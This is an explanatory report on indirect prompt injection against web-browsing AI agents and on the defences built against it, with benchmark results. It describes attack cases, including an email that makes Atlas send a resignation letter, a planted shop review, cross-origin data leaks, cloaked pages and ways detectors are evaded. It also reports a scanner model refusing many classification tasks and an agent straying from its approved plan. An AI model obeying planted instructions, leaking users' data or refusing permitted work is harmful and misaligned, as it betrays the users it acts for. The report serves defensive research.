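# Source filters, content scanners and runtime monitors against the hijacking of web-browsing AI agents

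## How a web page can take over a browsing agent

A web-browsing agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. OpenAI builds one into its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer developers tools to build their own. People use these agents for tasks such as comparing prices, filling in forms, managing email and finding flights. For these tasks, an agent has to read a lot of text written by strangers, often while it has access to its user's accounts.

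In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a forum post, a shared document or an email, hoping to make the agent serve the attacker instead of the user. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the agent. The agent is hijacked if it follows the planted instructions against its user's wishes. A hijacked agent could forward private mail, send money or delete files, since it can do most of what the user could do in the same browser.

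Developers defend agents by limiting which sources they may read, scanning content for planted instructions, training the model to ignore such instructions, and monitoring the agent as it works so that they can pause it or block an action. Any of these defences can miss attacks or interfere with harmless work, so judging one fairly requires measuring how often it does each.

### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of an agent cannot touch a browser. It takes in text and images and produces text. A separate program, which developers call a harness, connects the model to the browser. Google's *Computer use*, the documentation for its Gemini models, and OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describe nearly the same cycle:

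1. The user makes a request, for instance for a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii on certain dates.
2. The browser fetches a page.
3. The harness turns the page into a form the model can take in, usually a screenshot, sometimes text from the page's code.
4. The model reads the page together with the user's request.
5. The model proposes an action, such as a click at a given position, a scroll or some typing. Google's recent models add a short statement of intent, for example "Click the search box to type the destination."
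6. The harness carries out the action in the browser, captures the changed page and sends it back to the model.

The model then reads the new page, and the cycle repeats until the model stops proposing actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this cycle of requests and results, which repeats without user input, the "agent loop". The model can read many pages before the user looks at the screen again. It can also send several actions in one batch, so the harness may click, type and press a key before the model sees the result of the click.

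An attacker's options depend partly on whether the model receives a page as text or as a screenshot. A web page's code contains text that the browser never displays, such as labels for screen readers, and a harness that extracts text may pass this on to the model. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on attacks of this kind, cites a test by Verma and Yadav on 280 static pages. Instructions placed in such hidden text changed the model's summary of the page in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model. A screenshot leaves out whatever the browser does not draw, but instructions in plain view can work too, and researchers have encoded instructions in images through changes that people do not notice.

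### Why planted instructions work

The problem starts when the model reads a web page. Google's harness sends the user's prompt and a screenshot of the page in a single request, so the model receives the user's instructions and a stranger's text in the same input. A developer can label which text came from the user and which came from the page, but the label is just more text in that input.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the weakness to how a language model works. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, with no separation between instructions and data.

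Older systems had the same flaw, and engineers fixed some of them for good. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares LLMs with the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so someone could command the switch by whistling into the phone. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for something like a name. Programmers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the entry to the database separately so that it cannot treat the entry as a command.

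Language models have no such remedy yet, and the NCSC thinks it quite possible that they never will. OpenAI's guide tells developers to treat page text, emails, PDFs and on-screen messages as untrusted, and to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission. It also includes wording for this rule that developers can adapt for the agent's own instructions. The rule is sensible, but it too reaches the model as text, and only the model's training gives it more weight than a stranger's email. A database engine enforces its separation every time, whereas a model follows the rule most or nearly all of the time, and developers can find out how often only by testing.

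OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody expects to eliminate either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison shifts responsibility from the vendor to the user, because scams exploit human inattention, which education can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a flaw in the model's architecture. The objection is right about the location of the flaw but weaker on education, since developers train models against these attacks much as companies train staff against phishing. OpenAI and The Decoder agree that nobody has a complete fix.

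### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025) demonstrates one such attack from start to finish. OpenAI found the exploit using an automated attacker that it had trained to search its own agent for weaknesses.

Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* describes an attack that starts with an email to the user. Below the signature, the attacker hides instructions telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. Later, while the email is still unread, the user asks Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply. During this task the agent opens the latest unread email, which puts the attacker's instructions into the model's input alongside the user's request. The agent treats the planted text as authoritative and sends the CEO a resignation letter on the user's behalf, without ever writing the out-of-office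 reply.

The user in this story makes none of the mistakes that security training warns about, such as clicking a suspicious link or opening an attachment, and may not even have seen the email. The attacker uses the agent's existing permission to read and send mail rather than exploiting a bug in the browser or the mail service. The agent is what security researchers have long called a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

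The Decoder and Zenity Labs both report that, after a security update, the agent detects the planted instructions in this email. The Decoder adds that it asks the user how to proceed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents* calls the scenario hypothetical, which slightly understates it. OpenAI describes it as a concrete exploit and uses the word "hypothetical" for another example, in which an email induces the agent to forward tax documents. Still, the exploit came from OpenAI's own testing, and the company reports no real victim. In its post, OpenAI also does not report how many attempts the automated attacker needed, or how often the updated agent still fails against similar emails.

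### Where each defence could have stepped in

Each kind of defence acts at a different point in the agent's loop, and the attack that sent the resignation letter to the CEO went through all of those points.

| Moment in the loop | What happens in the example | Defence that could act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads the content | The agent is about to open an email from a stranger | Source filter |
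| Once the content is text or a screenshot | The email contains instructions below the signature | Content scanner |
| While the model reads | The model meets two conflicting requests | Adversarial training |
| When the model proposes an action | The model proposes sending a letter to the CEO | Action check |
| Over several rounds | The agent drops the out-of-office reply and turns to a resignation | Output monitor |

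A source filter is a rule or model that uses the origin of content to decide whether the agent may read it. The email in the example is in the user's own webmail, on a site the user trusts, so a filter based on website would let it through. The filter would have to be based on sender instead, but an email assistant that cannot read mail from strangers would be of little use.

A content scanner checks web pages and tool results (whatever comes back when the agent uses a tool) for planted instructions. Here it would have had specific instructions to find. But ordinary email is full of instructions, most of them legitimate ("please send me the report by Friday"), and the scanner has to pick out the ones meant to hijack the agent. Google offers developers a scanner for screenshots, but they have to switch it on.

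Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them. It changes the model itself, so no extra component has to run alongside it. OpenAI's update combined a newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it, and the demonstration alone is not enough to tell which of the two caught the email.

An output monitor watches a running agent and can pause it or block its actions. An action check is an output monitor that compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. The comparison is easy in this case because setting up an out-of-office reply doesn't require a resignation letter. It would be much harder if the user had told the agent to go through the inbox and "take whatever action is needed", a kind of prompt that OpenAI advises against. In Google's loop, an internal safety system can also return a decision alongside a proposed action to allow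 it, require the user's confirmation or block it.

The user's confirmation is the last chance to stop the letter. OpenAI's developer guide lists sending anything on the user's behalf among the actions that always need fresh approval, and its December post describes agents as designed to ask before sending an email. The company does not explain why this step failed to stop the resignation. In its own tests of Atlas, Zenity Labs found that the agent sometimes asked permission before opening an embedded link and sometimes opened it without asking.

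### The proposal in "AI Agent Traps"

*AI Agent Traps*, a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers on the preprint server SSRN, is mostly a catalogue of attacks sorted by target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, the interactions among many agents, and the human who oversees them. A short section near the end covers defences, including four technical layers.

Developers build the first layer before anyone uses the agent, by fine-tuning the model (training it further after the main run) on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Franklin and colleagues add that training on explicit written principles may help a model refuse manipulative instructions. The other three layers work at runtime. Source filters rate the credibility of outside content before it enters the agent's input. Content scanners, which the researchers liken to anti-malware software, check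 the content that gets in for hidden instructions or suspicious discrepancies. Output monitors flag abnormal shifts in behaviour and can automatically suspend the agent.

The defences are stacked so that an attack that gets past one layer still has to get past the next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, also groups defences by where they act and also concludes that no single control is enough. It lists a simpler measure too, which is to convert each page to plain text and strip out scripts and other markup before it reaches the model. This would remove many hidden instructions, but it would probably not have removed a paragraph of ordinary text under an email signature.

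Franklin and colleagues "briefly outline" these layers of defence and leave evaluation and benchmarks to future research. For content scanners they cite one paper, from 2009, long before language-model agents existed, and for source filters and output monitors they cite nothing. The paper is a reasonable guide to where defences might go, but it gives no evidence about how well any of them works.

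Parts of the catalogue suggest how attacks might get past the proposed layers of defence. Some websites could detect a visiting agent and serve it a different page from the one people see, so a scanner that fetches the page separately might inspect a clean copy. An attacker could split instructions into pieces that look harmless individually and make sense only once agents combine them. Planted text can be presented as something legitimate, such as a security audit, to satisfy whichever model checks it. A hijacked agent might also wear its user down with requests until they approve everything. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin says that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept, but the paper describes the split-up instructions as "more hypothetical" at present and attacks on the human overseer as largely unexplored.

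Besides technical defenses, the researchers suggest web standards for marking content intended for AI, reputation scores for domains, and clearer law on who is liable when a hijacked agent commits a financial crime. They also warn that attackers will adapt to any defense.

### Four measures

Comparing defences requires four measures. To illustrate them, suppose a content scanner inspects 1,000 emails, 100 of which contain planted instructions.

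| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with planted instructions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless email | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (18 of 900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks (90 of 108, or about 83%). Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row of the table, so they don't change with the proportion of attacks in the mailbox. Precision uses both rows, and it drops steeply when attacks are rarer than the one in ten assumed here.

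The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, so it measures the scanner and agent together. Suppose a scanner blocks 90 of 100 attack emails before the agent sees them, and the agent follows the planted instructions in four of the ten that get through. The attack success rate is 4%, lower than the scanner's 10% miss rate because the agent ignored the instructions in the other six emails.

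That 4% is the share of attempts that succeeded. The rate can also be measured by scenario, where a scenario is one user task paired with one attacker goal. Suppose the 100 attack emails were five attempts at each of 20 scenarios. If the four successes fell in four different scenarios, the attacker got through in 4 of 20, or 20%. A developer who reports 4% and a critic who reports 20% can both be right about the same test, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows its unit.

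Testers also have to define what counts as achieving the attacker's goal, since an agent might start drafting the resignation and then stop. Franklin and colleagues cite a benchmark called WASP, in which simple human-written injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's goal far less often.

The same caution applies to comparisons between experiments. Franklin and colleagues report an average attack success rate of around 20% from a study by Alizadeh and colleagues, who used fairly simple injections in simulated banking tasks to try to make agents email out personal data. They also report rates above 80% from a study by Shapira and colleagues, who tested five web-browsing agents with injections that posed as helpful guidance for the task at hand. The second study's agents may have been weaker, its attacks better, or its goals easier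 to reach, and the two percentages alone don't show which.

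## Limiting which sources the agent may read

A source filter allows or blocks content based only on where it comes from. The agent never reads instructions from blocked sources, so it cannot follow them. The filter does not have to recognise an attack, so attackers cannot get past it by rewording one. Its drawback is that it treats all content from a given source the same way.

Some source filters block text written by strangers. Others block sites where an agent hijacked elsewhere could do serious damage, such as a bank's website, even though the bank's own pages are unlikely to contain planted instructions.

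### Lists, permissions and scores

The strictest filter is an allowlist, which names the only sources the agent may read. Firefox's AI mode comes close to an allowlist with one entry. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026 and found that the model in Firefox receives information about a page only when the user clicks a "Summarize page" button, and then only the text of the outermost page. This leaves an attacker little to exploit, but the agent also cannot click or type, so it can't do tasks such as booking a flight.

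An agent that runs errands has to visit sites that nobody listed in advance, so someone has to write a new allowlist for each task. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has a mode in which the agent first shows the user a plan, including the domains it expects to visit, and waits for approval. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* documents a case where a user asked for a summary of a page and approved a simple plan, and the agent then went to Wikipedia, which the plan did not mention. The detour was harmless and no attacker was involved, but it showed that the list only described the model's plan and did not restrict the browser. If only the model enforces the list, an attacker who hijacks the model can also bypass the list.

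Blocklists instead name the sites to restrict. Anthropic bars its extension from some sensitive categories of site, including banking. Chrome's agent can visit sites on Google's list of sensitive ones, such as those that handle banking or personal medical information, but it asks the user first. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls this check deterministic. Ordinary code compares the address with the list, so planted text cannot affect the comparison by manipulating a model.

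Several browsers also ask for permission tab by tab. Brave's agent, Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome read several tabs at once only if the user adds them to the request. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, only Microsoft's Copilot in Edge freely read tabs from different sites.

The web is too big for people to judge every site for a list. Reputation scores are an attempt to automate that judgement. Franklin and colleagues proposed them for domains but did not test them. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) reviews research on news media, which is further along. Several groups have trained classifiers to score an outlet's bias and factual accuracy, mostly from how the outlet writes. Schlichtkrull's earlier system instead gathers outside evidence about a source and gives that evidence to the model.

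Even the best scoring method has no record to work from when a site is new, and a patient attacker can build up a good record. Schlichtkrull gives the example of fake charities that appear right after a disaster, when users want to donate quickly and the web holds little evidence about who is behind the appeal. Schlichtkrull also describes financial fraudsters who spend time earning trust before they take the money. Scores can also be biased. Journalists in one study rated claims by men as more credible than claims by women, and Schlichtkrull warns that systems built on such judgements could systematically exclude marginalised voices.

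### Origins and frames

A web page often contains frames, which are areas that another site fills, usually with an advertisement. Browsers keep the two sites' content apart by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. All three must match exactly, so the "http" and "https" versions of an address have different origins, as do a shop's addresses with and without "www". Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read data that belongs to another. An advertisement in a frame therefore cannot read the page around it or a bank balance in the next tab.

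An agent can carry data across that boundary by reading one site and then typing into another. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, four agents read frames from other origins: Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Against Atlas, the researchers used an outer page to steal a frame's contents and a frame to steal the outer page's contents.

An agent can leak data with no attacker present. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open-source browser BrowserOS a page with someone's private information in an embedded frame, and asked its agent to write a summary of everything into a text box on the outer page. The agent copied the private information into the text box in every run.

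Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. Google had published a design for doing so a month earlier, in December 2025.

### Agent Origin Sets

Google calls its design Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps track of the origins that the agent may use. Parker's description comes down to these steps:

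1. The user gives the agent a task, and the planning model, which reads pages and picks the next action, proposes origins to visit.
2. A gating function decides which of these origins are relevant to the task. It never sees the content of web pages, so a page cannot address it directly.
3. Each approved origin goes into one of two sets. The agent may only read the origins in the read-only set. In the read-writable set it may also click and type.
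4. Chrome withholds content from every other origin. An unrelated advertisement frame still appears on the user's screen, but the model never receives it.
5. If the planning model wants to move to a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic (a model that compares actions with the user's request) first checks that the origin is relevant. The same check applies when a page tries to move to a new origin by itself.
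6. If the model wrote the new address itself, ordinary code also checks that the address is a known, public one.

The last step closes a leak through web addresses. An address can contain any text, and the server that receives the request receives that text too, so a hijacked agent could give away a secret just by visiting an address that contains it. The step works because an address made up for one victim would not be among the known public ones.

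Pages the user has explicitly shared can inform the agent's plan, but they cannot add an origin to either set. Chrome similarly separates reading from writing for tools other than web pages.

Chrome's own code enforces the sets, so they restrict the agent more strictly than the plan in Claude in Chrome does. The decision about which origins are relevant is less dependable. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Google makes this decision and how well it withstands malicious input. The gating function cannot read a malicious page, but the planning model, which proposes the origins, can. During a search for flights, a hijacked planner might propose an attacker's site with a name like a travel agency's, and the gating function would have to reject it without seeing its content.

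According to Parker, the first version Google shipped tracked only the design's read-writable set, because the team found it hard to find the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affected users' tasks. With only that set, Chrome cannot let the agent read a site while barring it from clicking there. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, a few weeks later, that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other origins. Their result doesn't prove that a gate failed, though, because they had asked about the page, and a frame on that page could count as relevant.

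The updates since then have been modest. Chrome's agent feature, auto browse, reached users in late January 2026. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that the team was tuning its defences based on real use and had built more sets of test attacks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published in August, again describes limiting the agent to relevant origins, but mostly covers features for companies. Employers can apply their data-leak rules to agents as well as staff, an agent cannot open data that its employee has no right to see, and the browser history marks pages the agent opened in the background. Neither update mentions the read-only set.

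Google tests Chrome's agent with automated attacks and uses the attacks' success rates to judge each engineering change. It has not published any of those rates, or the gate's recall or false-positive rate.

### Two shops and a planted review

Suppose a user asks the agent to compare the price of a kettle at two online shops and put the cheaper one in the basket. Under the full design, the gating function approves both shops and probably makes both read-writable, since either could be cheaper.

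The first shop's page includes a frame from an advertising network. The network has nothing to do with kettles, so Chrome leaves the frame out of what the model receives, including any instructions from an attacker who bought the advertising space.

Further down the page, the attacker has posted a customer review containing instructions for AI agents. The review has the same origin as the rest of the shop's page, so the model receives it along with the price. The user then depends on other defences, such as the model's training and a classifier that Chrome uses to check each page for planted instructions.

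If the agent follows the instructions in the review, the origin sets still limit the damage. The agent cannot open the user's webmail unless the gate accepts webmail as relevant to buying a kettle, and it cannot send data to an address the attacker invented. It can still take any action within the two shops, such as putting the more expensive kettle in the basket or posting something it read at one shop as a public review at the other.

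### Strangers' text on trusted sites

Many of the most useful sites consist largely of text by strangers. Wang and colleagues built imitations of pages on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, all sites that a reputation score would probably rate well. In each run, an agent first handled private information on another site, such as an insurer's or an airline's, and then did a harmless task on a page where the attacker had planted instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if the exact private data ended up on that page.

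ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). The researchers wrote the instructions by hand, without an automated search for better wording. The leak rate varied by site, from 12 of 30 runs on GitHub to 29 of 30 on Google Forms, where an attacker can control the whole form.

A filter that works by origin must approve or block a whole forum, because all the posts share an origin. Take a forum with 10,000 posts, five of which contain planted instructions. If the filter approves the forum, its recall there is zero, and it blocks no harmless posts. If it blocks the forum, it stops all five attacks but also blocks the 9,995 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of 100%. A recall figure for such a filter would therefore depend heavily on which sites the testers chose. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published one for its lists of sensitive sites or its site permissions.

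An alternative is to let the agent read widely but restrict where the information can go afterwards. SOPGuard, built by Wang and colleagues, does this in BrowserOS. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which earlier data it drew on, and the new text inherits those labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it stops and asks the user.

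The difficult part is working out which origin labels a new text should inherit. A cruder system that labeled every new text with every origin the agent had visited would raise an alarm at almost anything the agent typed on its second site. SOPGuard's labels were much more accurate. With data from two to ten origins, their overlap with the correct labels was at least 0.955 (1 is a perfect match) for the two stronger models tested.

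With SOPGuard on, the share of runs with an unauthorised transfer fell to zero. Task completion did not change measurably, and tasks took 2 to 6% longer. A transfer counts as unauthorised only if data crosses between sites without SOPGuard asking the user, so someone who clicks "Approve" by reflex gets no protection. SOPGuard would also miss an attack that makes the agent choose a more expensive kettle, since clicking a button moves no text from one site to another.

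A site's reputation can also be based on different content from what the agent reads. Some websites can recognise an agent and serve it a different page, as Franklin and colleagues warned, so a score based on the page people saw would not cover the agent's version. Even when people and agents get the same page, some agents also read its hidden text, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found with ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome.

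Some deceptions need no hidden text. Schlichtkrull uses the term "botbait" for fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human buyers away in plain words, while the sellers hope an automated buyer will pay anyway. These listings can also appear on sites with excellent reputations.

### False information without an instruction

Schlichtkrull's main concern is the "attack by content", which contains no instructions. For example, a website might sell air tickets for £100 and falsely promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket may well buy one there while doing exactly what its user asked. A scanner that looks for planted instructions won't find any, and a false claim can read just like a true one. The useful evidence is who is making the claim and what other sources say about it, so judging the source matters more here than it does against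 planted instructions.

Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios about charities, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each, a research agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. The 19 models tested included the document in 89% of scenarios on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 62%.

Schlichtkrull then gave the models a short critical background check on the source, and the average fell to 15%. A note refuting the document's claims, used alone, lowered it to 39%, and the two together lowered it to about 5%. The effect of the background check varied widely between models. It cut Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 90% to zero, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 97% to 50%.

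This is the best measurement of credibility warnings so far, but it tested them under best-case conditions. Schlichtkrull prepared the warnings for the test, so all of them were appropriate. In practice a machine would have to produce them, and the best automated fact-checkers get only 60 to 65% of real-world claims right. All 60 documents in the test were attacks, so it gives no false-positive rate, and a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

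A credibility filter that misses some false passages may prevent a smaller share of an agent's errors than the share of false passages it removes. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents by placing a program between them and their search tools that slipped false passages into the results. The agents then judged whether various claims were true. With no false passages, 8% of their definite verdicts were wrong. The figure rose to 40% when one passage in ten was false and 58% when five in ten were. A filter that removed four of those five passages would have prevented only about a third of the added errors. Newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better, but their error rate still averaged 42.5% with five false passages in ten.

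The study also suggests that a filter should not judge credibility by tone, because it could make the same mistakes as the agents. False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often (55%), ahead of formal, academic-sounding ones (42%) and rumours (37%). The agents were also about twice as likely to reject a true claim when it was worded with a scientist's usual caution, such as "results suggest".

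Zhan and colleagues also built navigation traps, in which fake academic papers cite one another and an agent that follows the references uses up its allotted steps. They tested two lightweight filters against both kinds of attack. A perplexity filter screens out text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Spotlighting, in this study, meant prompting the agent to scrutinise whatever its tools returned. Both act on the text regardless of its source, so the results are only indirect evidence about source filters.

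| Filter | False-content attacks that succeeded | Navigation traps that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

The traps were easy to stop, probably because following references in a circle leaves a visible pattern. False content was harder to stop. Depending on the filter, these attacks still succeeded about a third to just over half as often as they did without one. Zhan and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory, and the differences between the three filter setups are too odd to rely on, because adding the perplexity filter to spotlighting let slightly more attacks through, yet the agents completed more harmless tasks.

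With every filter in the table, agents failed at roughly three to four of every ten harmless tasks that they would have completed without one, because they had become suspicious of legitimate results too. Loosening the perplexity filter's threshold recovered some of the loss, raising completion from 48% to 58%. Zhan and colleagues suggest cross-checking sources and tracking where each claim came from as a more promising approach, but they have not yet tested it.

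## Scanning pages for planted instructions

A content scanner can catch instructions that a stranger has planted on a trusted site, such as the review on the kettle shop's page. Source filters handle this kind of attack worst. The hard part for a scanner is avoiding false alarms, because web pages are full of harmless instructions such as "Add to basket" and "Enter your email address to continue".

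### What a scanner reads and returns

The same page can reach a scanner in several forms, which researchers call views:

- HTML is the page's code, hidden text included.
- Markdown is plain text with light marks for headings, links and lists. It drops most of the code, so it is shorter and cheaper to process.
- The accessibility tree is a simplified outline of the page's text, buttons and fields, meant for screen readers and similar tools.
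- A screenshot contains only what the browser draws.

Some agents combine different views of a page. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that receive a screenshot with a numbered box around every button, or captions that a second model has written for the page's images. Attackers can also exploit these captions by subtly altering a product photo so that the captioning model writes their instructions into the caption.

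A scanner works best on the view the agent will read, or on one that contains at least as much. A text scanner misses instructions that appear only in an image, and a screenshot scanner misses hidden text that the agent reads from the HTML. The scanner also needs the original content rather than an AI summary. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) strip out AI-written summaries before scanning because planted text may already have influenced the model that wrote them.

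Most trained detectors return a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which a page is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A general-purpose model prompted to classify a page usually returns only a yes or no, which leaves the developer little to adjust. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless pages. They suggest that a system which handles flags more efficiently could accept a false-positive rate of 5% or even 10% in return for higher recall.

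### What happens after a flag

The crudest response to a malicious page is to drop it. BrowseSafe replaces the page with a placeholder explaining that the content was malicious, because an agent that sees only a failed request may try again. The placeholder leaves out the details of the attack because the agent might follow the instructions while describing them to the user, or its description might help the attacker improve them.

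A gentler option is to cut out the flagged segment and let the agent read the rest. The scanner then has to locate the planted text as well as detect it, and a wrong cut can ruin a harmless page. *DriftNet* (2026) points to one method, AttnLocate, that analyses the model's attention to look for the passages driving an agent's choice of tool. Attention is the set of internal weights that control how strongly one part of the input affects another.

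Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scanner that checks files, web pages and other tool results before they enter the agent's context. If something looks like an attack, the scanner leaves the content intact but adds a warning telling Claude to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. In the browser, Claude may also check with the user before acting, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. A false alarm does little harm because the agent can still use the page, but the warning only helps against a real attack if the model follows it.

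*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) proposes a variation in which a flag adds a few words of prepared reasoning to the start of the model's response, and the model continues from there.

Chrome's classifier stops the agent from acting on flagged content but does not keep the planning model from reading a malicious page.

A scanner can also flag borderline pages for further checks. Zhang and colleagues propose sending these pages to a slower model that reasons more carefully. If that model lets a page through, they would make the later checks on the agent's actions stricter.

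### Four ways to build a scanner

The quickest way to build a scanner is to write a prompt for a general model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested sixteen models this way in *BrowseSafe++* (2026). In their prompt, they define several kinds of attack, give examples and tell the model to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent is clear. The model returns 0 or 1 with a short explanation.

Prompting a general-purpose model to classify pages needs no training data, but it can be slow. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while GPT-5 took around two. Some models also refuse the task. In the 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones. A developer can treat each refusal as a flag, but that raises the model's false-positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%. A model that classifies pages well is also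 not necessarily safe as an agent, since models often followed instructions that they had flagged in a separate test.

The second design is a small model fine-tuned only to detect attacks. Meta's PromptGuard-2 has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run without a graphics processor. BrowseSafe's detector has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, and it takes less than a second per page. A detector like this can check everything an agent reads with little computation, but its quality depends heavily on its training examples.

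A probe is even smaller. It is a simple classifier that reads activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Since the agent computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no work. But its builder needs access to the model's internals, as *DriftNet* notes, so a company that rents a closed model cannot add one.

Anthropic calls its page scanners probes, which suggests that they read the model's internal activations, but its announcements describe only what the probes scan, not how they work. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Anthropic screens internal activations for another purpose, to catch people misusing Claude for cyberattacks. Anthropic first deployed its page probes with Claude Opus 4.5 and has since trained them on more types of attack. In November 2025, the company said its classifiers looked for commands in hidden text, manipulated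 images and deceptive interface elements.

High scores in academic tests of probes do not necessarily show that the probes can detect planted instructions. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) cites probes by Dong and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The harmless cases in the usual test are other moments from the same attacked runs, before the planted text arrives or after the agent has moved on. These moments differ from the attack in their timing and in how much text the agent has just read, so a probe can score well by tracking position or length.

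*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. It tests several detectors that read a model's internals, all on the same 1,000 harmless cases, which are built from templates that match the attacks. It also scores successful and unsuccessful attacks separately.

Parker describes a classifier in Chrome that checks each page while the planning model works out its next step. If the result arrives before the agent is ready to act, the user waits no longer than usual, whereas a scanner that must finish before the agent can read adds a delay to every page. BrowseSafe hides its delay in the same way. Parker concedes that the classifier cannot flag everything that might influence the model.

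Neither Parker nor Anthropic's announcements give a recall or false-positive rate for these scanners, so most published evidence on detecting planted instructions in web pages is about prompted models and small detectors.

### How early detectors went wrong

A probe that tracks text length has learned a shortcut, a clue that works in the test but has nothing to do with the attack. Two benchmarks from late 2025 suggested that many web scanners also relied on shortcuts.

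WAInjectBench, from October 2025, contains 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, such as comments, emails and labels. Liu and colleagues tried to match the two groups by taking the harmless pieces from the same categories as the malicious ones. None of the detectors in their main test had been trained on attacks against web agents.

One of these detectors uses known-answer detection. It prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. The detector's recall was zero for every attack in the benchmark.

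The best single text detector was PromptArmor, which prompts GPT-4o to look for malicious instructions. Its recall was 28% overall, and its false-positive rate was about 0.1%. Combining all five text detectors, so that a flag from any one of them counted, raised recall only to 31%.

These averages combine very high and very low detection rates. PromptArmor caught 92% and 96% of the explicit instructions in web text from two of the attacks. It caught none of the pieces without an explicit instruction, which made up 39% of the malicious text, and only 1% of a set of pop-ups that surrounded the instruction with other text. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one group of attacks to remove the explicit instructions but keep the intent, PromptArmor's recall fell from 70% to 36%.

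Training on web attacks was not enough to fix this. A simple classifier trained on one family of attacks caught 90% of the attacks in that family but none from the other families.

The first BrowseSafe benchmark, published in November 2025, has 14,719 pages and tests for shortcuts more directly. Zhang and colleagues added distractors to both attacked and clean pages. These are harmless features that resemble places where attackers hide text, such as code comments, hidden form fields and labels for screen readers. Across more than 20 detection models, average balanced accuracy, which gives attacked and clean pages equal weight, was 90% without distractors and 81% with three. Many models had apparently been treating a complicated page as a sign of an attack.

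Wording also affected average accuracy, which was 85% for blunt commands but 75% for instructions disguised as ordinary page text. The attack type with the lowest average accuracy was instructions in languages other than English.

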